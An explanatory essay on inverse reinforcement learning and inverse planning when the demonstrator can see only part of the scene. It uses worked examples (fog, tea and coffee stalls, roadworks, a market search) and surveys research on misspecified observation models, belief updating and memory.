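# Inferring What a Demonstrator Can See: Inverse Planning and Reward Learning under Partial Observability

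## Background: reading goals from actions when the actor sees only part of the scene

What people do is evidence of what they want. Cognitive scientists study how people infer one another's goals from their actions, and engineers build machines that make similar inferences, so that a robot can help with a task or learn to do it by watching. These inferences easily go wrong when the person who acted could see only part of the scene. Suppose a woman walks down an unfamiliar street in thick fog and passes a bakery without stopping. If the fog hid the bakery, her route is no evidence about whether she wanted bread, but someone who later traces it on a map might conclude that she didn't. To infer what she wanted, an observer has to take into account what she could see.

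The woman in this example is the demonstrator, the person whose actions someone watches. The person with the map is the learner, who watches and infers, and a learner can equally be a machine. (Robotics papers mostly call the demonstrator "the expert", even when the task is crossing a room.)

### How wants turn into actions

To infer wants from actions, a learner needs a theory of how wants produce actions. The usual choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where the walker and the shops are. It also has a set of actions, and the probabilities of where each action leads from each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Finally, a reward function assigns a number to each state and action according to how much the demonstrator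 wants it.

Planning is the search for actions that bring the most reward in total, not just at the next step. Crossing a road is a small nuisance, but it is worth doing if the bakery is on the other side. An action's expected value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward a demonstrator can expect from taking action a in state s and acting sensibly afterwards.

People don't always take the best action, so most models let them slip. Softmax choice is the standard way to do this:

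P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Better actions are more likely, and a larger β (beta) makes worse actions rarer. Suppose the fog has lifted and the walker sees the bakery. Going in is worth 2 units more to her than walking on if she wants bread, and 2 units less if she doesn't. A walker who wants bread still walks on about 12% of the time when β is 1, and about 2% of the time when β is 2.

Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards. The learner starts with a prior, meaning the probability it gives each goal before seeing anything, and multiplies it by how likely the actions would be under that goal:

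P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

The learner starts with a 50% probability that the walker wants bread, and β is 1. If she can see the bakery, she walks past it 12% of the time when she wants bread and 88% of the time when she doesn't, so seeing her walk on lowers the learner's probability to 12%. If fog hides the bakery and she has no idea it is there, she walks on with the same probability whether or not she wants bread. The learner, with the same prior and seeing the same route, should then stay at 50%.

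### Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Two fields developed this backwards inference under different names. In machine learning it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means estimating a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. Stuart Russell proposed the inverse problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell worked it out for Markov decision processes (MDPs) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that a given policy, a rule that picks an action for each state, was optimal. They then characterised every reward function that would make it optimal, meaning that no departure from the policy, in any state, leads to a higher expected value.

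Many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it gives the actor no reason to prefer one action to another. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their remedy was to choose the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently. They offered this as a heuristic, and nothing in the behaviour itself favours that reward function over the others that fit.

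The name "inverse planning" comes from psychology. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people guess each other's goals by doing roughly the calculation above. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched short films of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The participants heard that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. Every film paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The model penalized each step the dot took before reaching its goal, so the dot followed the shortest path, apart from some softmax noise. The version that best matched people's ratings also allowed the dot to change goals along the way.

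In two of that experiment's films, the dot took the same path around the end of a wall, which was solid in one film and had a gap in the other. When there was a gap, participants thought it less likely early on that the dot was heading for the goal the gap led to, because a dot with that goal would have taken the shortcut. The model makes the same inference. But the inference is sound only if the dot knew about the gap, since a dot that couldn't see it would go around the wall whatever its goal.

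Inverse planning and IRL differ mostly in purpose, since psychologists want to predict what people will infer and engineers want a machine to infer correctly. Baker and colleagues used both names for the same idea, citing Ng and Russell. Their model chose among a few goals and put a prior on them, whereas Ng and Russell searched a whole space of reward functions without a prior. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, narrowed that difference by putting a prior on reward functions and treating each of the demonstrator's actions as evidence. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe it in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey of how machines learn from demonstrations. Control theory has a third name, inverse optimal control, which the survey traces to work by Kalman in 1964.

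The reason to recover the reward, instead of having the machine copy the actions, is that the reward carries over to new situations. Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot learning where to put its feet. A record of good footsteps is of little use on different ground, but a reward function that scores the stability of each foothold still works there. A mistaken reward also carries over, so errors in recovering it matter more.

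### When the demonstrator cannot see the whole state

In an MDP, the demonstrator always knows the current state. A learner that models the demonstrator with an MDP therefore makes the full-view assumption that the demonstrator knew everything about the scene that the state describes. Baker and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly, calling their model a special case in which the agent has full perceptual access, so its beliefs match the environment. They also sketched a more general scheme, in which access to the scene shapes belief, and belief and goal together shape action, but they left formalizing it for later.

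Russell's 1998 statement of the IRL problem, which Choi and Kim quote, gives the learner measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment. This allows for an agent that sees only part of the state. Most later algorithms used MDPs, where the sensory inputs have no separate role because the agent knows the state. Choi and Kim objected that an "omniscient agent" is often too strong an assumption. An expert may be doing the best that anyone could with limited senses.

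Their alternative, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), keeps the states, actions and rewards of an MDP but removes the demonstrator's direct knowledge of the state. Instead, she gets an observation after each action, and an observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state. In fog, "grey blur" is a likely observation whether or not there is a bakery ten metres ahead. The demonstrator forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and revises it with each new observation. She plans from this belief. An MDP is the special case in which every observation reveals the state.

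The reward function still depends on the real state, however much of it the demonstrator can see. Fog changes what the walker does to get bread but not how much she likes it, so a learner can hope to separate what she can see from what she prefers. A POMDP can also explain actions that look pointless in an MDP. For example, the walker might cross the road just to read a street sign. A learner who assumes that she already knows where she is has to suppose that she made a mistake or likes that side of the street.

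Researchers still assume a full view partly because it makes the computation much easier. Many IRL methods have to solve the planning problem again for each reward function they try. In an MDP, the best policy depends only on the current state. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) notes that the best policy in a POMDP may need an unlimited memory of past observations.

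### Whose view is limited

"Partial observability" in the title of an inverse reinforcement learning paper can refer to three situations: the demonstrator has a limited view of the scene, the learner has a limited view of the demonstrator, or both. The subject here is the demonstrator's limited view.

In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi (2021) had a robot learn to sort onions by watching a person do it. Other workers on the factory line can block the camera's view of the person, and the robot can't always tell a blemished onion from a good one. The person sees the onions clearly, and Suresh and Doshi model the person with an ordinary MDP, so the difficulty is that the robot is missing data. To deal with this, they summed over the ways the hidden parts of the demonstration could have gone, weighting each by its probability. The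 robot arm then sorted onions on a conveyor more accurately than with an earlier method.

A better-placed camera would solve much of that robot's problem, but it wouldn't help the learner with the map, who already knows exactly where the woman walked and where the bakery was, and is missing only what she could see of the street. When the learner's view is limited, the demonstrator's choices still depend on the true state, and the learner has to average over the states and actions it missed. When the demonstrator's view is limited, her choices depend on what she has observed, so a learner that explains them by the true state will go wrong even with a perfect recording.

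The literature does not separate these cases very well. Djeumou and colleagues use IRL "under partial information" to mean that the learner sees only part of the demonstration, while the expert typically knows everything about the environment. Yet they name Choi and Kim's paper as the closest to their own, and in that paper the expert's senses are limited. The term "observation model" also varies in meaning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) studied a robot that hides from a patrolling robot and works out the patroller's movements mainly from the loudness of its motors and wheels. Their observation model links the patroller's position and actions to what the hidden robot hears. Below, the term always means the rule for what the demonstrator can see.

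Osa and colleagues do separate the cases. In one of their examples, which reverses the fog story, a person walks around an obstacle that the robot fails to see. The robot learns to make the same detour and keeps making it when nothing is in the way. They also list the expert's own observations among the things a learner may see only in part, and warn that a learner in this position can be wrong about the policy behind the behaviour.

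*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates what a person believes about the objects around them when neither has a full view of the scene. The robot sees the person only occasionally. Between sightings, it assumes they took a plausible route, found with a standard path-planning algorithm, and works out what they would have seen at each point. If the person went through a different room, the robot infers that they saw things they did not.

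### What someone saw and what they can see

A learner that accounts for the demonstrator's limited sight can try to infer the percept, which is what the demonstrator saw at a given moment, or the observation model, which is the rule that governs what they can see in general. For example, "She did not see the bakery" describes a percept, while "She can see about ten metres in this fog" is a simple observation model.

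*In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's percept as o = φ(s, θ), where s is the state, which the robot sees in full, and θ (theta) is the width of the person's viewing angle. The function φ keeps whatever lies inside that angle and masks the rest. As the person walks and turns, o changes, while θ stays fixed for the whole interaction. The robot doesn't know θ and estimates it from the person's actions, so it is inferring an observation model. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, the designers instead gave the robot an approximate field of view for the person, which it uses to compute percepts. It finds the objects within the field of view, draws a straight line from the person to each one, and discards any object whose line hits a wall.

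A learner that knows the state and a rule like φ can calculate the percept, but it can't work out the rule from the state and the percept, because many rules lead to the same percept. The woman may have missed the bakery because of the fog, because she is short-sighted, or because she only ever looks straight ahead. All three explain today's walk equally well, but they predict different things for tomorrow, when the fog has gone. A single percept may be enough to explain one action, but the learner needs the rule to predict what someone will do elsewhere. It usually has to infer the rule from actions alone, since records of behaviour often leave out what the person saw.

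Demonstrators can also be wrong about their own sight. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) presents a method for inferring the POMDP an agent assumes it is in, which may differ from the one it is really in. The tests used simulated agents in a neuroscience task, catching fireflies in virtual reality. On the foggy street, a walker who thinks she would notice a bakery from across the road, and sees none, decides that there isn't one and heads home. Another walker with the same eyesight, who realises how thick the fog is, crosses over to check.

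## How a wrong assumption about sight becomes a wrong goal

A man comes out of a station on a foggy morning and has to buy one drink. A tea stall is visible four steps to his left, and a coffee stall is hidden by the fog two steps to his right. The drink he prefers is worth 10 units to him, the other is worth 4, and each step subtracts 1. He walks to the tea stall. A learner is given the locations of both stalls and has to infer from his choice which drink he prefers.

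### Tea in plain view, coffee in the fog

If the man can't see the coffee stall, he gives it a probability of 0.2. Should he walk into the fog and find nothing, he has to come back and buy tea, which makes eight steps in all. These are the values of his two options:

| | Walk to the tea | Walk towards the coffee, seeing it | Walk towards the coffee, not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (10 − 8) = 2 |
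| Prefers coffee | 4 − 4 = 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (4 − 8) = −1.6 |

Suppose that his first choice follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and that he makes no slips after that. With two options, the rule reduces to

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(value of coffee walk − value of tea walk))

A man who prefers tea walks to it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 6)) = 0.9820, whether or not he can see the coffee. A man who prefers coffee and can see it walks to the tea with probability 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 0)) = 0.0003. If he can't see the coffee, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.6 − 0)) = 0.8320, because walking into the fog has a lower expected value than walking to the tea.

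The learner starts with equal priors on the two preferences, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. Under the full-view assumption,

P(prefers tea) = 0.9820 / (0.9820 + 0.0003) = 0.9997

A learner that knows the fog hides the coffee gets

P(prefers tea) = 0.9820 / (0.9820 + 0.8320) = 0.54

Both learners watched the same walk and have the same map. One is all but certain, and the other has learned next to nothing.

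A third learner is uncertain whether the man can see through the fog, and assigns that a probability of one half. It compares four combinations of taste and sight, all equally likely at the start. The probabilities of the tea walk under them add up to 0.9820 + 0.9820 + 0.0003 + 0.8320 = 2.7963. The two combinations in which he prefers tea contribute 1.9640 of that total, so the probability that he prefers tea is now 0.70. The two in which he can't see the coffee contribute 1.8140, so the probability that he can't see it is now 0.65. The walk is therefore also weak evidence that he can't see the coffee, because a man who prefers coffee and can see it would hardly ever walk to the tea.

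The next day is clear, so he certainly sees both stalls, and he walks to the coffee. A man who prefers coffee does that with probability 0.9997, and a man who prefers tea with probability 0.0180. The third learner multiplies each of its four numbers by the matching probability:

| | Foggy day: tea | Clear day: coffee | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea, sees through fog | 0.9820 | 0.0180 | 0.0177 |
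| Prefers tea, can't see through fog | 0.9820 | 0.0180 | 0.0177 |
| Prefers coffee, sees through fog | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Prefers coffee, can't see through fog | 0.8320 | 0.9997 | 0.8317 |

The products add up to 0.8674. The probability that he prefers coffee rises to 0.8320 / 0.8674 = 0.96, and the probability that he could not see through the fog rises to 0.8494 / 0.8674 = 0.98. The clear day provides strong evidence that he prefers coffee, and that preference makes it more likely that he could not see on the foggy day.

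The full-view learner learns much less from the clear day. It can choose only between the first and third rows, so it still gives "prefers tea" a probability of 0.98 and treats the coffee as a slip. A second clear morning at the coffee stall would lower that probability to about 0.5, and it would take a third to reverse the conclusion the learner drew from one foggy morning.

The learner's inference should depend on what the man believes about the fog as well as what he can see in it. A coffee drinker who thinks the chance of a hidden stall is above one third does better, on average, by going to look. If the man thought the chance was one half, his walk to the tea would be evidence that he prefers tea, and a learner given that belief would assign "prefers tea" a probability of 0.89. If he had no idea there might be a stall, the learner should stay at 0.50, as with the bakery in the fog.

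### When the demonstrator knew more than the learner thinks

The opposite mistake is to assume that the demonstrator couldn't see something they did see. A driver sees across the fields that there are roadworks beyond the next bend, so she turns off the main road and takes a longer lane through the woods. The learner wrongly thinks that the bend hides the roadworks from her and that she expects a clear road.

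The main road normally takes 5 minutes, the roadworks make it 15, the lane takes 8, and each minute costs her 1 unit. The learner again starts with two equally likely possibilities: she cares only about time, or she also enjoys the lane by an amount worth 6 units. If she expected a clear road and cared only about time, she would take the lane with probability 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 5)) = 0.05. If she also enjoyed the lane, the probability would be 0.95. So if the learner assumes she expected a clear road, seeing her take the lane raises the probability that she enjoys it from 0.50 to 0.95. If the learner correctly assumes she saw the roadworks, that probability stays at 0.50, because she would almost certainly have taken the lane either way.

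In an AI Alignment Forum essay on misspecified models in IRL (models whose possibilities don't include the truth), Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can go wrong by misjudging what an agent knows. If the agent has more information than the learner thinks, a sensible plan can look irrational. If the agent has less, the learner may conclude that the agent doesn't value something it merely failed to find. They give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed has to find another motive, such as a fondness for walks.

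Medical records are a practical case of the first kind. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical example in which doctors give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. The doctors see the blood pressure, but the dataset omits it. Ordinary IRL might then infer that B has the higher reward and that 25% of the doctors are acting suboptimally, even though every doctor chose correctly. A softmax learner with β = 1 would reproduce the pattern by assigning B a reward about 1.1 units higher than A's for every patient.

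### Confident errors and lost information

A wrong assumption about sight doesn't always produce a wrong goal. Sometimes it only makes the learner less certain than it could have been. Bayes' rule shows which to expect, because the learner's odds between two goals change by a single ratio:

P(action | goal 1, assumed view) / P(action | goal 2, assumed view)

If the assumed view makes this ratio large in favour of the wrong goal, the learner becomes confident and wrong. If it brings the ratio close to 1, the learner throws away evidence. In the two stories, the result depends on whether the fact in question was a reason against the action or a reason for it:

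| | The fact is a reason against the action | The fact is a reason for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Learner wrongly thinks they knew it | Confident error: he misses the coffee, and "prefers tea" gets 0.9997 instead of 0.54 | Lost information: she is unaware of the roadworks, and "likes the lane" gets 0.50 instead of 0.95 |
| Learner wrongly thinks they didn't | Lost information: he sees the coffee and passes it up, and "prefers tea" gets 0.54 instead of 0.9997 | Confident error: she sees the roadworks, and "likes the lane" gets 0.95 instead of 0.50 |

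So a learner can't avoid inferring wrong goals by always assuming that people see very little, because that assumption would help in the fog but not at the roadworks.

For a learner to be confidently wrong, its list of possible goals must also include a wrong goal that fits the action. Suppose the coffee stall is away that morning and the man walks into the fog to look for it. A learner that accounts for the fog gives "prefers coffee" a probability of 0.90. A full-view learner assumes he knew the stall was gone, so the trip wastes four steps whichever drink he prefers. It treats the trip as a mistake and leaves the probability at 0.50. If its list had included "enjoys walking in fog", it could have become confident in that goal, much as in the café example.

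*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies a closely related problem, in which a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In its opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. The robot makes the full-view error of assuming that the shopper saw both packs, and infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper's model is simpler than the fog case because an option is either in the person's choice set or absent from it, so the model can't represent a shopper who suspects that there is a cheaper pack somewhere and decides not to look.

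They then simulated people and robots in small grids with patches of lava and a goal square, and varied how the robot was wrong about which options the person had. When the robot's set contained all the person's options and more, as under the full-view assumption, the robot typically ended up less certain than it should have been. The median loss from acting on the mistaken reward was zero for every kind of error, but the average loss was much worse for some kinds than for others. The largest losses came when each set had options the other lacked and the best option overall was only in the robot's set. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for their true reward, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

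In one test, the simulated person has a plausible human bias. They consider only routes that end at the goal, so they take a long one through lava. The robot wrongly assumes that they also considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava altogether. Its conclusions are underconfident and also badly wrong, which shows that a less certain robot can still be far from the truth.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that some of these errors cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either set, and the robot is as likely to have the larger set as the smaller one, the expected loss is zero. The tea drinker in the fog is an example of a harmless mistake, since he would have gone to the tea anyway and the full-view learner happens to be right about him. But the theorem averages over mistakes in both directions, so it doesn't cover a robot that always assumes a full view and therefore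 errs in only one.

A learner can also become confident in a wrong goal and then lose that confidence as evidence accumulates. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. The learner assumed that she was rational apart from random slips, whose frequency it estimated. After six days it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she did it, the learner's estimate of whether she cared returned roughly to where it had started, because it now attributed all her behaviour to frequent slips. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights immediate costs, never became confident that she didn't care. Alice's problem is procrastination, not poor sight, but a learner that lacks the right explanation for a demonstrator's behaviour in fog can also infer a false preference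 and then, when that fails, treat the behaviour as noise.

### What an assistant does with the wrong goal

Suppose the learner is an assistant that will fetch the man's next drink, and bringing the wrong one leaves him 6 units worse off. If he prefers tea with probability p, where p is at least one half, then asking him first is worth 6 × (1 − p). This is about 2.8 units for the learner that knows about the fog, so it should ask unless the question would bother him a lot. For the full-view learner it is only 0.002, so that assistant fetches tea without asking. It also has no reason to mention the coffee stall, since it thinks he already knows about it. An assistant in the car that makes the opposite error keeps sending the driver through the woods after the roadworks have gone, which adds three minutes to each trip.

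A learner can predict behavior well and still have inferred the wrong goal. On foggy mornings, "he prefers tea and sees everything" predicts a walk to the tea 98% of the time, and the man does walk there 83% of the time, so the learner would look fairly accurate until the weather changed. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example, in which a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time, but it fails when a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will ignore the shortcut.

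When the evidence fits several goals, an assistant can choose cautiously. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that it consider every reward function that fits the evidence, find the largest loss each of its options could cause, and take the option for which that loss is smallest. While both tastes are still possible, fetching either drink risks a loss of 6, whereas asking risks only the nuisance of a question. But this limit on the loss holds only if the true reward function is among those that fit. If the learner assumes that the man saw everything and never slips, only a preference for tea fits his walk. The assistant then fetches tea and calculates a worst-case loss of zero, because the mistaken full-view assumption has removed the ambiguity that the method is meant to handle.

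Cooking-game simulations by Fu and colleagues provide some evidence that a wrong assumption about sight hurts performance in practice. One of their robots inferred what the simulated human was doing by assuming that the human saw the whole kitchen. Teams with this robot delivered an average of 0.69 dishes per game, against 1.16 for teams whose robot ignored the human. Adding a program that steered the robot into the human's view helped the full-view robot most, raising its average to 1.06, and Fu and colleagues attribute this larger gain to its false assumption. That assumption probably explains only part of the robot's poor performance, because the robot also did much worse than the one that ignored the human when the human could see in all directions (1.02 dishes against 1.70). Walls still blocked some of the view in that case, but the assumption was much closer to the truth.

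### How far a wrong model can distort the reward

The fog example has two goals and one choice. Theorists have asked more generally whether a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator leads the learner to infer a reward that is only slightly wrong.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a demonstrator that turns a reward function into a policy by some rule g, and a learner that assumes a different rule, f. The learner has unlimited data, so it knows the policy exactly, and it picks a reward function that would produce that policy under f. The learner's model is robust to the error if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one, which can mean either that both have the same best policies or, more strictly, that both rank all policies in the same order.

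A learner that assumes the demonstrator chooses perfectly is not robust to any error in that assumption. A learner that assumes softmax choices recovers a reward function with the correct best policies if and only if the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It can also recover the correct ranking of all policies, but only if it is wrong about nothing except the value of β.

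We can fit the man's first choice into this framework because that choice depends only on his situation. In thick fog, a coffee drinker goes to the tea 83% of the time although the coffee is the better choice, so the softmax condition fails. In a thin haze, where he gives the stall a probability of 0.6, he goes to the coffee 96% of the time. The condition holds for that choice, and the full-view assumption does little harm. The harm therefore depends on whether his limited sight changes what he usually does.

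Skalse and Abate also proved that almost any reasonable model fails if it has the wrong transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each state) or the wrong discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay). These proofs require exact equivalence, so they don't settle whether a small error in the model does only a little damage.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the effect of misspecification with a distance between reward functions. The distance ignores differences that can't affect how policies rank, rescales what remains, and ranges from 0, when both functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. A wrong β is still harmless, but they proved that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities or the discount rate rules out any guarantee that the inferred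 reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated.

This is because behaviour reveals only what an action is worth on average. A learner with slightly wrong probabilities can divide that average wrongly between the possible outcomes, assigning a huge reward to one and a huge penalty to another. The proofs rely on pairs of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under one set of probabilities and differ greatly under another. If the learner has good reason to rule out such pairs, the result may no longer hold. It describes the worst case and does not show how often a learner would meet one.

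Another theorem in the same paper shows that small changes in the demonstrator's policy can also lead to large errors, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) give a longer treatment of all these results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they acknowledge that their proof establishes large errors only for reward functions very close to zero, which few demonstrators are likely to have. The conference paper's version of the theorem is less limited, since it also covers reward functions of a fixed size.

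None of these theorems covers a wrong observation model. The longer treatment assumes an MDP and lists partial observability as a possible extension. The closest result is the one on transition probabilities. A man who gives the hidden stall a probability of 0.2 makes his first choice as if walking into the fog led to coffee one time in five, while the full-view learner assumes that it always does. This comparison works only for a single choice, because over several steps his actions would also depend on what he remembered seeing, which the framework cannot represent. The section "What choices alone cannot settle" discusses the separate question of whether sight and goals can be told apart at all.

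Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they too have a negative result. For any dataset with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the learner's model but leads the learner to make a very large error. But this construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and they argue that real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

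Hong and colleagues' positive result limits the average squared error in the reward's parameters to (2/c) times the gap between the real and the assumed behaviour. The gap is a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as one reward rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. The result also assumes that the data single out one reward function. The researchers found small reward errors in tests with several simulated biases and with data from real people, but they also give a simple navigation problem that breaks the log-concavity condition. Skalse and Abate object that nobody knows how often this condition holds, and that two reward functions can have similar parameters and still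 rank policies in opposite orders.

Much of this disagreement is about worst cases versus ordinary ones. The optimistic result is less reassuring when sight is limited, because it guarantees a small error in the reward only if the error in the model is small. In the thin haze, the gap between what the coffee drinker does and what a full-view model predicts is about 0.15. In the thick fog it is about 6.2, some forty times as large. If thick fog is rare, the average gap stays small, but the full-view assumption is still a large error on the mornings when the fog matters.

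Experiments with other human limitations give similar results. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given a simulated person's type of irrationality with learners that always assumed softmax choice. The harm from assuming the wrong model was much larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted planner takes a nearby reward because it looks only a few steps ahead and misses a better one farther away. The softmax learner assumes that the planner weighed both rewards, and infers that the nearby one can't be much worse than the distant one.

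## From scene to action: modelling what a person sees, believes and does

When the demonstrator has a limited view, the model that a learner runs backwards has three steps: from scene to percept, from percept to belief, and from belief to action. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write them as a product of probabilities:

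P(percept | scene) · P(new belief | percept, old belief) · P(action | new belief, desires)

The observation model gives the first factor and also affects the second, because what she concludes from seeing no bakery depends on how far she thinks she can see.

### From scene to percept

The simplest observation model in common use lets the demonstrator see in every direction, except where walls block her view. Architects call the region she can see an isovist. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) uses this model. What she sees rules out every arrangement of the scene that doesn't match it. If she has a clear line of sight to an empty corner, the bakery can't be there.

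People can't see behind them, so other models narrow the isovist to a cone that turns with the head. In architecture, *On the Information Scape of Spaces* (2024) does this with "directed partial isovists" and treats the choice of direction as a trade-off, because a person facing one way misses what lies the other way. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) puts the field that both human eyes cover at about 120 degrees. The simulated cooks in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) see within a 90-degree cone, a half-circle or a full circle, each with a maximum distance.

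A designer also has to decide what the person knows without looking. Those cooks always know the floor plan and where the appliances and their teammate are, since real cooks know their kitchen and can hear each other. Fu and colleagues' simulated cooks know less, and treat any square they have never seen as blocked.

The main models differ in the probability they assign to her noticing an object. Let d be the object's distance from her and α the angle between the direction she faces and the object. Let v be 1 if the straight line to the object is clear and 0 if a wall crosses it. The last column applies each formula to a bakery 12 metres away and 50 degrees to her left, with nothing in between.

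| Observation model | Chance that she notices the object | The bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Isovist | v | 1 |
| Cone of angle θ | v if α ≤ θ/2, otherwise 0 | 1 if θ = 120°, 0 if θ = 90° |
| Cone with maximum distance R | as for the cone if d ≤ R, otherwise 0 | 0 if R = 10 m |
| Isovist with lapses | v · (1 − ν) | 0.90 if ν = 0.1 |
| Fog | v · exp(−d/L) | 0.30 if L = 10 m |
| Fog and looking away | v · exp(−d/L) · exp(−(α/w)²) | 0.15 if L = 10 m and w = 60° |

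Baker and colleagues included the constant ν (nu) in their 2011 model to allow for someone who fails to notice a thing in plain view. In fog, the chance of noticing something should fall with distance. An exponential is a reasonable choice because contrast fades exponentially with distance in even fog, and a smaller L represents thicker fog. The width w makes the chance fall gradually at the edge of the demonstrator's vision. These smooth formulas also prevent some implausible inferences. For example, if she turns towards a bakery 61 degrees to her left, a learner that gives her a sharp 120-degree cone of vision has to attribute the turn to chance, because the bakery is one degree outside the cone.

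Any model that includes α requires the direction she is facing, which a camera across the room often can't show. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* uses the direction of the person's torso, estimated from the hips and shoulders, so it misses whatever she sees by glancing sideways as she walks. It also ignores the possibility that one object hides another, which its designers justify by noting that this was uncommon in their tests.

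### From percept to belief

The rule for revising a belief after each percept is the Bayes filter. If she takes action a and then observes o, her new belief b′ in each state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts where things will be after the action, and the first factor corrects that prediction using what she sees. When nothing in the scene moves except her, only the correction changes her belief about where things are.

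Suppose the woman is looking for a bread stall in a market with nine squares. A wall fills two of them. The stall is at A, at B, or away today.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | A | wall | B |
| **Centre** | | wall | |
| **Bottom** | she starts here | | |

From the bottom left she has a clear line of sight to A, two squares away, but the wall hides B. It is foggy, with L equal to four squares, so if the stall is at A she notices it with probability exp(−2/4) = 0.61 and misses it with probability 0.39. She sees no stall. Then she walks through the bottom middle, where the wall hides both places, so her belief stays the same. From the bottom right she has a clear line of sight to B, and again she sees no stall.

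| | Stall at A | Stall at B | Stall away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of seeing no stall from bottom left | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Belief after the first look | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Chance of seeing no stall from bottom right | 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Belief after the second look | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Each new belief is the old one multiplied by the chances in the row between them, then rescaled to add up to 1. The first look makes B more likely even though she hasn't seen B, which is why she might then walk across the market. After looking at both places, she still thinks the stall is more likely to be there than away. On a clear day, the same two looks would have convinced her that it was away.

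If observations are always accurate, the correction only deletes possibilities. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) models a player who searches boxes for keys. The player's belief is a weighted list of possible states, and any state that conflicts with what the player sees gets a weight of zero.

The filter in the fog example treats every look as independent evidence, so if she stood at the bottom left and looked twice more, her probability for A would drop from 0.21 to 0.04. But in real fog, a second look from the same place reveals almost nothing new, because the same fog is still in the way. A designer can fix this by including the fog's thickness in the state, so that several failed looks also make her think the fog is thick.

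### Memory

In a Bayes filter, the belief retains all the relevant information from past observations. People forget, so a learner that models the demonstrator as having perfect memory makes a milder version of the full-view error.

Fu and colleagues made their simulated cook forget an ingredient's location 40 timesteps after last seeing it. They reasoned that a cook would be useless if it forgot everything on turning away, but unrealistic if it never forgot. The household robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* instead models the person as remembering every object indefinitely. That probably does little harm in its tests, which lasted about a minute, but it would be a worse assumption for a person who had been away from the house for a month.

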